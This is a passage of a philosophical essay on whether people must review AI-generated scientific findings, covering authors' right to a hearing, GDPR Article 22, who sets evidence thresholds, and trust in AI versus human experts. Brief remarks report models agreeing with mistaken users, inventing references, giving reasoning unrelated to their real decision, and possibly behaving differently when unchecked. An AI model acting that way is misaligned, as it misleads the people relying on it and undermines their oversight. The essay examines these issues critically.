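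The doctors would gain more from being able to see the evidence and dispute the decision. Kant defended a similar freedom when he argued that citizens had to pay taxes they considered unjust, but must be free to publish their objections as scholars. Similarly, a hospital could require its doctors to give a dose that an AI evaluator had approved, as long as they could examine the data and criticise the decision in print.

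Critics can also reply that thinking for oneself is compatible with deferring to others. The philosopher Jonathan Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* (2022) starts from the fact that on nearly any question somebody else is better placed to find the answer. A motorist who chooses a good mechanic and believes what he says about her brakes hasn't given up her judgment, because she used it to choose him. Under the strong assumption, a doctor who thought for herself would have good reason to choose the AI evaluator.

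The best reply is that choosing well takes judgment, which people can lose by not using it. An essay in Palladium uses the example of the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Eugene Garfield introduced it in the early 1960s to help librarians select journals. It came to signal prestige and now influences funding and tenure, although people can game it. The essay argues that the more researchers rely on such measures, the weaker their own judgment becomes. A committee that defers to impact factors may have stopped asking whether they measure what it cares about.

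This reply supports only a modest duty. People should be able to say why they trust an evaluator, notice when those reasons no longer hold, and then stop deferring. To keep that ability, they need to judge some findings themselves, but they can choose which, just as someone who ought to give to charity can choose the charity. Kant called such duties imperfect. Accepting one finding unread would not show that a doctor had neglected this duty.

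### A hearing from someone the author can persuade

Suppose a researcher spends three years on a study of kidney disease, and a journal's AI reviewer rejects it in a minute. The review is competent, but she thinks one criticism is based on a misreading. She writes a careful reply, but no person at the journal will read it.

Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches at the University of Bath's School of Management, argues in Times Higher Education that such a system rests on a misunderstanding of what review is. He sees peer review as one of the few remaining places where members of the scientific community talk to one another. A peer detects errors, but she also knows the disputes to which the paper belongs, has struggled with the paper long enough to see what the author was trying to do, and may be persuaded by the author. Language models, Bhardwaj says, have no stake in whether a finding is true and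 cannot be embarrassed by being wrong. He also asks whether authors would put less effort into persuading a language model, and whether papers would improve less as a result.

Better AI feedback could remove the worry about improving papers, which is instrumental, but the idea that an author is owed a reader she can persuade does not depend on how useful that reader is. Two philosophers help to explain this idea, although neither was writing about peer review.

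Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), discusses reasons that people give one another by making demands. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, her pain is a reason for anyone to want him to move. But she can also tell him to get off because he has no right to stand there. That reason depends on her authority to make the demand and his obligation to answer to her. An author who replies to a review similarly demands that the reviewer either answer her point or withdraw the criticism.

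Miranda Fricker argues in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that people can wrong someone as a knower. Her central case is a listener whose prejudice leads him to believe a speaker less than she deserves. Her argument does not by itself favour human reviewers, because they sometimes mark authors down for their names or their English. An AI system that ignored both might wrong an author less.

The case for a human hearing therefore also needs the claim that ignoring someone's reasons slights her as a knower, even when the verdict on her work is correct. The full argument is that an author presents herself as having reasons for her claims, and whoever judges her work owes it to her to consider those reasons and to change the verdict if they are good enough. Its last premise is that only a person can do this, and its conclusion is that a person must hear her before the journal finally rejects her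 work.

The weakest premise is that only a person can be persuaded. AI reviewers do change their verdicts when authors revise their papers, sometimes far too easily. But a human reviewer who is persuaded also comes to believe the claim. She may rely on it in her own research, and colleagues can remind her of it when she reviews the next paper on the subject. AI reviewers don't usually carry a position from one review to the next, but developers could build one that did. If it gave up its positions only for good reasons, the premise would be much harder to defend.

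This argument is about protecting authors, so it applies only to work that has a human author. If an AI system produced the 1,000 findings by itself, rejecting one wrongs no author, whether a person or a machine rejects it. Work that people and AI systems produce together falls in between. A researcher who devised the question and interpreted the results has reasons to defend, even if an AI system ran the statistics. Someone who skimmed an AI-written paper and submitted it under her own name has much less to defend, although she should still have the chance to answer a charge of misconduct.

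A journal that followed the dignity argument alone would send human-written papers to human reviewers and AI-written papers to AI reviewers. The reverse assignment could catch more errors, because AI reviewers may share the blind spots of AI authors.

### The right to a human decision in law

European law already gives people something like a right to a human hearing. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. There are exceptions, such as when she has given explicit consent, but she can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law gives no guidance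 on what counts as a significant effect or how to judge the quality of the human review.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people affected by automated decisions, but it does not cover AI-generated findings themselves. Losing a research fellowship to an automated ranking might count as a significant effect, while the rejection of one conference paper might not. If an automated system refused a patient treatment because of an AI-generated finding, she might have a right to a human decision about her own case, but that right would not require anyone to review the finding.

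A proposed reform called the Digital Omnibus may weaken the right. According to EDRi (2026), a European digital rights group, it would move Article 22 of the GDPR away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, was still working on a compromise on the GDPR changes.

In the United States, Huq finds only tentative steps towards such a right. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that an algorithm's risk score could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community. Public pressure can have a similar effect. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. It went back to having people decide where to look, and found far fewer.

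Huq takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. But he doubts that such cases justify a general right to a human decision, and he thinks dignity may be a reason against one. A human official can be as hard to understand as an algorithm, and may also rank an applicant in minutes, dislike him for bad reasons and discuss his failings in front of others. An applicant might find a machine less humiliating because it doesn't judge him as a person.

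If someone mainly wants an explanation, another program may be able to give a better one. Huq suspects that the remaining reason for wanting human review is a wish for human contact, which may be little more than an aesthetic preference that later generations may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) similarly suggests that the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions.

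Huq's other doubt is about how human review affects everyone else. A human who can overrule a machine may correct its mistakes in some cases and add new ones in others. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the system does not rely on flawed data and meets the usual performance standards.

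By Huq's own reasoning, these doubts are weaker for research than for bail or welfare. He thinks machine decisions suit predictions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, but not questions with an ethical element. A new discovery may have few precedents, and its importance depends partly on values. However, Huq was writing in 2020 about systems that sort people into categories, and current language models will assess a paper's importance on request. If they came to do this well, defenders of human judgment could no longer say that machines can't make such assessments, and would have to argue about who is entitled to make them.

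A legislature can also create a right without deriving it from a philosophical theory. Shany (2023) examines how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights, including the right to a human decision, and lists broad political support among the justifications, alongside moral claims and analysis of the problem. If most people want a human judge, their collective choice is a reason to provide one, but this is an argument from self-government rather than dignity.

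### Whether respect requires the most accurate verdict

When a journal rejects a sound paper, the author may get little comfort from knowing that a human made the mistake. Suppose that an AI evaluator would wrongly reject 20 out of 1,000 sound papers, and human reviewers would wrongly reject 100. Giving the decision to humans out of respect for authors would then mean wrongly rejecting 80 more sound papers.

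Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines would be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This argument is convincing for bail hearings, where a judge decides what should happen to a person, but less so for peer review, where the reviewer is supposed to judge the paper and ignore who wrote it.

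A better reply is that the AI evaluator could decide on every paper, and authors who thought it had made a mistake could appeal to a person. She would need some real power, or the appeal would be a sham. It would be enough if she could order a new evaluation that took the author's argument into account and then explain the result, even if she couldn't accept the paper herself.

Giving hearings only to rejected authors who ask for them would take far less work than having people review everything. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 human-written papers and rejects 7,500. If a fifth of the rejected authors ask for a hearing, the conference would have to arrange 1,500 hearings, compared with 30,000 reviews if three people read every paper.

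Bhardwaj would want more than this, because he thinks only a peer can decide that a paper belongs in the field's conversation. But that is mainly a claim about who should run the conversation. An author can demand that someone answer her, but it is harder to see why she could demand that a human reviewer decide on everyone else's papers too.

### Seeking the truth as a vocation

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, describes the desire for truth as part of human nature, citing Aristotle's remark that all people by nature desire to know. It says that people help one another search for truth by sharing what they have discovered, or think they have discovered. It also says that intelligence has a contemplative side, an openness to truth that goes beyond any practical use.

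Someone could argue from this that humans should review findings because seeking the truth with others is part of a good human life, and weighing one another's claims is part of seeking the truth. On this view, a society should not organise science so that people only receive conclusions. The argument applies to everyone who would like to take part in inquiry, including students and amateurs. It covers AI-generated findings as much as human papers, but it doesn't require people to review any particular one. For example, a specialist who spends a month investigating one surprising result out of a thousand is seeking the truth, even if an AI evaluator approved the rest.

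The Vatican also limits this argument by holding that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, and that an unconscious patient has the same dignity as anyone else. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) addresses the protection of the human person in the age of AI, and USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements". So a scientist would keep her dignity in this sense if an AI system took over her reviewing. She might still lose the chance to follow a calling, which would matter for a different reason.

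The loss might be small, since people still enjoy playing chess decades after computers overtook the best players. But many scientists, unlike most chess players, hope to discover something nobody knew. If an AI system already has the answer, they may still enjoy working it out for themselves, but they won't be adding to what is known.

Even a serious loss to scientists would be a weak reason to make other people worse off. If human review delayed an effective kidney drug, patients could fairly object that their treatment was being held up for the sake of the reviewers' fulfilment. The argument is a reason for universities to keep supporting human inquiry, but only a weak one for journals to require a human to approve each paper.

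### Circular arguments and favouritism

Huq's complaint about the word "dignity" suggests a test for the claim that AI review offends an author's dignity, which is to ask what dignity requires. Someone who answers "a human judge" has only restated the conclusion. Defenders of human review can avoid this by saying what they mean without the word, for example that an author should be able to get an answer from someone she could persuade. People can then argue about whether that is true. Someone who rejects the Vatican's account of human nature would need another reason to value the search for truth, such as the satisfaction many people find in it.

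A more serious objection is that preferring human reviewers just favours our own species, which Peter Singer and other philosophers call speciesism. Suppose an AI system could weigh evidence, stand by its conclusions, and give them up when an author showed they were wrong. Refusing to let it review papers simply because it isn't human would resemble refusing a reviewer because of her nationality.

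An author's claim to a hearing can be defended against this charge of favouritism, because it rests on what the reviewer can do and not on the reviewer's species. But this also implies that the imagined AI system would be an acceptable reviewer. Wanting to think for oneself isn't favouritism either, since a woman can make up her own mind about religion without believing that she is better at theology than her neighbours.

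The Vatican's position is more open to the charge of prejudice, since it grounds human dignity in people's creation in the image of God. Believers can say that this is a reason and not a prejudice, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended siding with humans on secular grounds in "The Human Prejudice", where he denied that special concern for one's fellow humans is like racism. He may be right, but caring more about humans is not a reason to give them human reviewers if AI evaluators would serve them better.

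### If AI judged better

Of the three arguments, only the author's claim to a hearing creates a duty to a particular person about a particular piece of work. The claim holds even under the strong assumption, because an AI system could judge papers better than any human and still not be something an author could challenge and hold to its position. The duty is moderately strong. A journal shouldn't refuse hearings merely to save money, but it could postpone them in an emergency. A hearing doesn't entitle the author to a favorable decision.

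Thinking for oneself and seeking the truth would also remain valuable if AI judged better than people, but they leave people free to choose what to examine. For findings that no human wrote, they are the only dignity-based reasons for human review. An AI evaluator could decide on all 1,000 findings in such a batch without insulting anyone, as long as people could see the evidence, dispute the decisions and investigate any findings they cared about.

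## Collective self-determination as a reason for human review

Even if an AI evaluator decided on 1,000 findings without insulting anyone, the people who live with its decisions could object that they had no say. Suppose it judges that a solvent leaking from a factory into a town's tap water is safe. A resident who has no wish to study toxicology, and who has never had a paper rejected, could still object because she thinks people exposed to a risk should have some control over how large it is. Her objection makes sense only if accepting a finding involves more than getting the facts right.

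### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. He pointed out that people should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

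In the town, a regulator has to ban the solvent or allow it. If she bans it and it is harmless, the factory wastes $20 million on replacing it. If she allows it and it is toxic, the resulting illness costs $180 million. The expected costs of the two decisions are equal when the probability that the solvent is toxic is:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

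She should ban the solvent if the probability is above 10%. If an AI system estimated it at 15%, allowing the solvent would have an expected cost of $27 million (15% of $180 million), and banning it would have an expected cost of $17 million (85% of $20 million). This calculation assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that a dollar counts the same whoever loses it.

However, nobody can measure the $180 million in a laboratory, because it includes a price for illness. Someone who put it at $60 million would get a threshold of 25% and allow the solvent, yet could agree about every experiment with someone who put it at $180 million. A more accurate AI system might show them that the probability is really 14%, but not whose price is right. They may also have different things to lose, since the factory's owners pay for a false alarm and the residents fall ill after a miss.

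Findings carry similar risks even when no regulator is waiting for them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes. The scores suggest that such outcomes are hard to predict. If researchers wrongly accept that conclusion, governments may pass up policies that would have helped. If researchers wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may trust algorithms too much and harm the people they meant to help.

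Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They could report that the solvent is 15% likely to be toxic and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports 15% has accepted a claim about the strength of the evidence. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that values also affect earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who fears missing a danger more than causing needless regulation has a reason to count a borderline slide as a tumour.

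AI could make Jeffrey's proposal more practical. An AI system could give every slide a probability, carry that uncertainty through to the final estimate, and show how the result changes if borderline slides count as tumours. Someone would still have to choose which studies to include, and the regulator would still have to decide whether to ban the solvent. But the estimate would contain fewer hidden value judgments, so people could more easily leave it to the AI and choose the threshold themselves.

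### From thresholds to authority

Whoever sets the threshold for banning a solvent chooses for everyone affected, because the regulator can't ban it for one household and allow it for the next. Accuracy alone doesn't give anyone the authority to make that choice. A town can't get separate consent from every resident, as a surgeon can from a patient, so it needs a procedure that residents have reason to accept, such as a vote or an elected council.

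David Estlund makes a similar point against government by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Even if some people know best what the state should do, it doesn't follow that everyone else has to obey them. The same reasoning applies to an AI evaluator, so people should still choose the threshold.

But people can keep control of a choice without making it every time. Legislatures let agencies set limits on chemical exposure, and can overrule an agency that sets them badly. Similarly, people could let an AI evaluator apply thresholds, or even propose them, as long as they could take that power back in practice.

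Choices about what to study need authority for the same reason. Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that facts alone don't make a question significant. He thinks research priorities should match what people would agree on after learning about the options and one another's needs.

Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) gives a reason for sharing the judgment of evidence as well. She argues that scientists connect evidence to hypotheses through background assumptions, which may contain values that nobody has noticed. A community becomes more objective when people with different assumptions can criticise one another. This requires places to publish criticism, standards that everyone can see, the community's willingness to change its views in response, and equal standing for qualified critics. A journal that used a secret AI rubric would fail these conditions.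 But a journal could largely meet them by publishing the rubric and revising it when critics were right, even if AI applied it to every paper.

Heidari and Mohseni would divide authority over research between two groups. The public and its institutions would decide the goals, priorities and uses of research, and researchers would decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The two groups would share some choices, including how much evidence is enough when a mistake would do serious harm. They would not give either kind of authority to AI.

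### Whether a perfect AI could choose for everyone

An AI system that knew exactly what the residents valued could work out that they would choose a 10% threshold after a year of meetings, and spare them the meetings. It could also choose research questions, perhaps more fairly than scientists and funders, who now choose most of them with little input from the people affected.

Heidari and Mohseni grant that such a system might exist, and would welcome its proposals. They reply that people decide what they care about partly by deliberating, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

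Heidari and Mohseni also appeal to Kitcher, but he gives them less support than they suggest. Kitcher requires only that research match the decisions people would reach in the discussions he describes, whether or not anyone holds them. An AI system that worked out those decisions correctly could meet this requirement without consulting anybody. Their reply therefore depends on the election analogy.

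The analogy fits thresholds and priorities well. Residents who would have chosen 10%, but were never asked, have the same complaint as voters whose government cancels an election because the polls are clear. But the analogy doesn't fit findings of fact, because votes determine who wins an election but not whether a solvent is toxic. If an AI evaluator reports that the solvent damages liver cells, the residents can still demand to see the evidence.

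Accepting a finding involves estimating how likely it is to be true and deciding how likely it must be before it is treated as true. The election analogy is a reason to let people set that threshold, but not a reason for them to recalculate the estimate.

A writer in The Transmitter expects people to choose questions and allocate resources only until AI is better at it. AI might well become better at picking questions that lead to discoveries, and people should then take its advice seriously. But that skill would not show whose problems should come first when there isn't enough money for all of them.

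### Standards that nobody chose

Thresholds could end up inside AI evaluators without any public decision. Heidari and Mohseni cite a warning by Hochberg and Thrall (PNAS, 2026) that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, describes how this could happen. If an evaluator rewards only the visible signs of good research, researchers can be expected to produce more of those signs. For example, if it favours results that replicate and analyses planned in advance, researchers will put more effort into both and less into things that are harder to measure, such as better theories.

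Hullman would let AI check papers for plagiarism, invented references and missing materials, but she objects to AI ranking them by contested signs of rigour. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate, so an evaluator that ranked theories by accuracy would have held it back. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* similarly warns that science may get better at prediction within its current theories while losing the ability to ask new kinds of question.

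Hullman doesn't think developers can build an AI reviewer that authors cannot game. She wants developers to state what they think each sign shows and under what assumptions, and to treat their criteria as policies that other people can contest.

Musgrave presents a critical reading of AI review, in which locking a discipline's dominant views into review prompts is also a way of holding on to power, alongside a more hopeful one, in which editors get faster and better advice. He tried AI review himself and found it fairly satisfactory, but he does not want it to replace human judgment. He thinks the best human reviewers find what matters most in a paper, rather than listing every flaw, and help editors and authors judge how the field should work.

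Human reviewers entrench their views too. Azoulay and colleagues found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that after a leading life scientist died early, researchers who had not worked with that scientist published more in the field. Prompts may be easier to change than reviewers' views, since an editor could rewrite one in an afternoon, while persuading 500 reviewers might take decades. Elephant in the Lab's *AI as a tool to counteract anti-innovative scientific systems* suggests that carefully designed AI assistance could counteract a discipline's biases and pick out risky but promising research. However, retirement eventually removes human reviewers but not prompts, so whether a standard becomes permanent depends on who can edit the prompt and whether critics can make them do it.

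Standards can also spread by habit. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) argue that machine-generated wording can become a norm when people and institutions keep reusing it. For example, if AI reviewers kept asking for the same extra test, editors might start to expect it, authors might start to supply it, and newcomers might eventually take it for a rule. This may already have begun. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that language models may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.

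### Few suppliers

A bad standard does more damage when one company controls it. If 100 journals use their own reviewers, an author who thinks one journal demands too much evidence can try another. But if all 100 use the same company's evaluator on its default settings, the company could raise the threshold for calling a chemical toxic from 10% to 25% for all of them at once. The company might also have an interest in the result, for example if its evaluator were used to review studies of whether its chatbot harmed children.

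LaBRI's *The Industrialization of Research* lists political and industrial capture of the scientific agenda among the risks of AI-driven science. Heidari and Mohseni warn that if a few companies supply the AI systems science depends on, their design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others. They suggest publicly governed or open models for scientific use. Journals could instead limit each company's power by buying evaluators from several, but this would not give the public any more say over the companies' private standards.

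John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes an earlier and broader argument about rule by algorithm, modelled on Estlund's argument about experts. Danaher thinks public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that algorithms can undermine this even when they produce good results. He doubts that either resisting or accommodating such systems will succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

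Danaher was writing about government rather than scientific journals, but the two can be hard to separate. If a law banned every chemical that an approved AI evaluator classified as toxic, whoever set the evaluator's threshold would in effect be writing part of the law. Factory owners and residents would both be entitled to know the threshold and to challenge it.

### Scientists already decide without asking

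Supporters of automation can reply that nobody consulted the public about the standards scientists use now. For example, many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised that cut-off in the 1920s, and no electorate approved it. Heidari and Mohseni accept that current practice falls short of their ideal, but see this as a reason to include more people in the deliberation, not to replace it.

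The reply weakens the case for human reviewers more than they acknowledge. A toxicologist who reviews the solvent study for a journal represents neither the residents nor the factory. If she privately thinks that 15% is enough to call the solvent toxic, she imposes her own threshold on them, just as the AI evaluator would impose its developer's. Replacing the evaluator with her would not give the residents any more control. They would have much more control if their elected council approved a published threshold, even if a machine applied it to every chemical.

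The history of the 5% cut-off also suggests that people can reconsider a standard when they can see it. In 2017, 72 researchers proposed lowering the cut-off to 0.5% for claims of new discoveries. Critics answered that researchers should choose and justify a threshold for each study. Scientists could have this argument because the cut-off was public and they knew what it meant. A preference hidden in an evaluator's training would be much harder to debate.

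Still, people can't always write a standard that a machine could apply without making further choices. Hullman discusses checking a result by running every reasonable version of the analysis. Experts in the same field regularly disagree about which versions are reasonable, so an instruction to accept only robust results would leave that decision to the AI evaluator or its developer. People would need to look at the cases where such a choice changed the verdict, and either decide them individually or make the standard more precise.

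### How many findings people would have to decide

Suppose an AI evaluator estimates the probability that each of 1,000 chemicals is toxic, and the residents disagree about whether to ban chemicals above 10% or only those above 25%. The evaluator puts 850 chemicals below 10%, 90 above 25%, and 60 in between. Both sides would allow the 850 and ban the 90, so they disagree about only 60. They could examine those 60 one at a time, or vote once on the threshold and let the evaluator apply it.

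The residents might set different thresholds for different uses, because a false alarm about an essential medicine with no substitute would do far more harm than one about a floor polish. They might also ask the evaluator to send back any chemical that didn't fit a category.

Heidari and Mohseni similarly accept that full deliberation is demanding and that communities reserve it for important decisions. They count research priorities and the meaning of major findings among those decisions. They would let people delegate many routine choices to AI, provided that people set the standards and kept real authority to reject its proposals. Even in an emergency so severe that researchers had to skip the work of understanding, Heidari and Mohseni would want the people affected or their representatives to decide democratically whether to skip it.

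Self-determination is therefore a reason for people to decide case by case when a finding would change the way many people live, when the stakes are high and reasonable thresholds give different answers, or when the standards don't cover the case. For most findings, it is a reason only for people to control the standards. People also need enough information to notice when a standard is working badly, which probably means publishing the evaluator's estimates along with its verdicts.

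More accurate AI would shrink the part of this role that depends on inductive risk. As the evidence improved, more of the 1,000 chemicals would move towards 0% or 100%, and fewer would fall between the two thresholds. If an AI system could identify the toxic chemicals with certainty, nobody would need a threshold. The residents would still have to decide whether a solvent that made a few of them ill was reason enough to close a factory that employed a tenth of them.

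## Is relying on AI different from relying on human experts?

Residents can vote on how much risk to accept from a solvent, but they have to trust someone else about what it does to the liver. Few could follow the studies, and hardly any could repeat them, so they rely on toxicologists. If that is reasonable, why would it be less reasonable to rely on an AI system with a better record?

### How much people already take on trust

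In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argues that such beliefs are still rational if he has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for them. A resident who knows that a toxicologist has done the necessary research can rationally believe her, even if the resident couldn't do the research, judge it or understand it. If such beliefs were irrational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society discovered more.

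Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment from the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then analysed the results, measuring 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

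But Hardwig also says that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If 5,000 residents believe the toxicologist, the case against the solvent is no stronger than when she alone believed it.

### Why a good record might be enough

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that depending on AI in science raises no new problem compared with depending on human experts. His main example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody can fully follow how it reaches a prediction. Ortmann thinks scientists can still rely on such a system if tests have convincingly shown that it is reliable for the task and trustworthy researchers ran those tests properly.

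Combined with Hardwig's account, the argument has three premises:

1. It is acceptable for scientists to depend on human experts whose reasoning they cannot check.
2. What makes this acceptable is good evidence that the experts are reliable.
3. Tests can provide equally good evidence that an AI system is reliable.

It follows that depending on a well-tested AI system is acceptable for the same reason.

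Evidence that an AI system is reliable has to concern the kind of question it is being relied on to answer. Suppose that in the batch of 1,000 findings, 880 of the 900 about adults are true, but only 20 of the 100 about newborns are. The system is right 90% of the time overall, but a doctor who trusted it on that basis when treating a newborn would probably be using a false finding. Ortmann can accept this, because he asks for reliability in a given context.

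Ortmann's critics mostly deny the second premise. They think relying on human experts is acceptable partly because the experts understand their findings and can be held accountable for what they say. Duede (2022) disagrees with Ortmann in another way, arguing in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold2, are philosophically new. If he is right, scientists may be entitled to rely on AI, but for different reasons than those that justify relying on human experts.

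### Someone to question

Heidari and Mohseni reply to Ortmann that when people depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the finding and can be questioned about it, which is not the case when they depend on an AI system whose output no human understands. They allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but argue that science also aims at understanding. On this view, using AlphaFold2's predictions is not irrational, but relying on them still differs from relying on a colleague.

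In the physics experiment, an author who doubted a number could have found the colleague who produced it, but there may be no such colleague when an AI system produces the number. Rowe's *Epistemic accountability* describes three ways to hold a source to account: people can ask it to justify a claim, trace the claim to its evidence, and damage its reputation if it keeps making errors. Rowe thinks people can't hold generative AI to account in any of these ways. Language models tend to agree with users who are wrong, invent some of their references, and lose nothing when they make mistakes.

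An AI system can also answer questions about a claim without revealing why it made the claim. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning that current models write out can be a plausible explanation for an answer they would have given anyway. If a doctor asks why a dose is safe for newborns, a model might give a good argument that played no part in its recommendation.

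Human experts are not fully transparent either. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) points out that researchers cannot be aware of all their own assumptions. Scientists deal with this by documenting their work so that other experts can check it. An AI system could keep similar records. The argument from questioning is therefore weaker against a system whose data and code people can inspect than against one that only produces explanations.

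Questioning an expert is also less useful to people outside the field than it may seem. Hardwig says that a layperson can raise objections but has to let experts judge whether they are good ones. If the toxicologist tells a resident that his objection is mistaken, he may have to accept her judgment, even if the objection still seems right to him. The main benefit of being able to question her therefore comes from her fellow experts, who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A field that kept no experts who could judge the answers would lose most of that benefit, even if its AI systems answered every question.

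### Character as well as record

In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". He meant their moral character as well as their competence. A statistician who has never made a mistake could still invent the data for her next study, and a colleague who can't check her work has to trust that she won't.

Koskinen builds on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. Someone who trusts a person can be betrayed, but someone who relies on a thing can only be disappointed. A climber whose rope breaks may be angry with the manufacturer, but the rope hasn't betrayed him. Many philosophers of science think researchers need to trust each other in this moral sense, because they can't check everything their colleagues do. Researchers also have to trust their colleagues to make acceptable value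 judgments, such as how much evidence to demand.

Scientific instruments have seemed compatible with this view, because scientists who use one can trust the people who designed it and who understand how it works. Koskinen argues that some AI systems leave scientists with nobody to trust in the way the view requires. These systems are so complex that no human, including their developers, could know everything that matters about how they reach a result, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them.

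She gives the example of a small, brightly coloured picture that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. When they placed it in a scene, the classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was there. It wasn't entirely clear why this worked. The developers had not deceived anyone, but they couldn't have warned users about a weakness they didn't know existed.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that developers can be responsible for an opaque system's processing. He adds that some uncertainty is inevitable in any empirical science, including research done entirely by people. Drug companies, similarly, have to answer for their trials even when nobody knows exactly how the drug works. On this view, someone can be responsible for the system, but there may still be no one who can explain a particular result.

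In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) replies more radically that scientists don't need to trust one another at all. He uses "trust" to mean acting on the assumption that someone will succeed, and "rely" to mean acting on the assumption that they can and are trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters without trusting them to hit the ball, because even they miss more often than not. Scientists can similarly rely on a colleague when they have genuine signs of her competence and intentions.

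Machery was writing about relations between scientists, but his argument would remove one of Koskinen's objections. If scientists can do without moral trust, the fact that AI systems can't be trusted in that sense no longer distinguishes them from human experts. However, reliance in Machery's sense justifies only the belief that a claim might be true, so it creates a greater need for checking than trust does. A hiker who relies on uncertain directions, for example, will ask the next person she meets.

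Machery's account also requires the source to be trying to report on the basis of good reasons. It is unclear whether an AI system tries to do anything, although people can test whether it behaves as if it does. A good record on questions whose answers people already know is weaker evidence of this, because a system might behave differently where nobody can check. The same is true of people. Machery describes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after exciting first results, and later discovered that the colleague had made them up.

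Dormandy (2020), in *Epistemic Self-Trust*, argues that trust tends to serve people's ends better than mere reliance does. One possible reason is that a person may try harder because she knows others are counting on her. A developer might respond this way, but there is little reason to expect AlphaFold2 to.

### When AI does the testing too

Ortmann's argument requires researchers who can be trusted to have tested the AI system properly, which limits how much automation it can support. These researchers may not know why AlphaFold2 predicts a particular shape, but they have evidence that such predictions are usually right. Hardwig's chain still ends with people, but their evidence is about the system rather than the protein.

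| Source of a finding | Who can give the reasons for the finding | Who has evidence that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | The expert | Her colleagues |
| AI system that people have tested | Perhaps nobody | The people who tested it |
| AI system that only other AI systems have tested | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps nobody |

A supporter of automation can use Ortmann's argument to defend the second arrangement, but not the third. An AI evaluator's own tests cannot show that the evaluator is reliable, so scientists would need a separate reason to believe them. They could test the evaluator themselves, but that would apply the second arrangement to the evaluator.

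This makes the disagreement with Heidari and Mohseni smaller than it first appears. They worry that AI will also take over the checking, whereas Ortmann's condition would keep people in charge of establishing whether AI is reliable. But it wouldn't require them to examine each finding, and the people who tested the AI might not understand any of the findings that their tests made it reasonable to accept.

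### Letting another judgment replace one's own

How far should a reviewer defer to a reliable AI system? In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when people have good reason to think they are more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out themselves, they should let the authority's belief replace their own reasons rather than add it to those reasons as further evidence.

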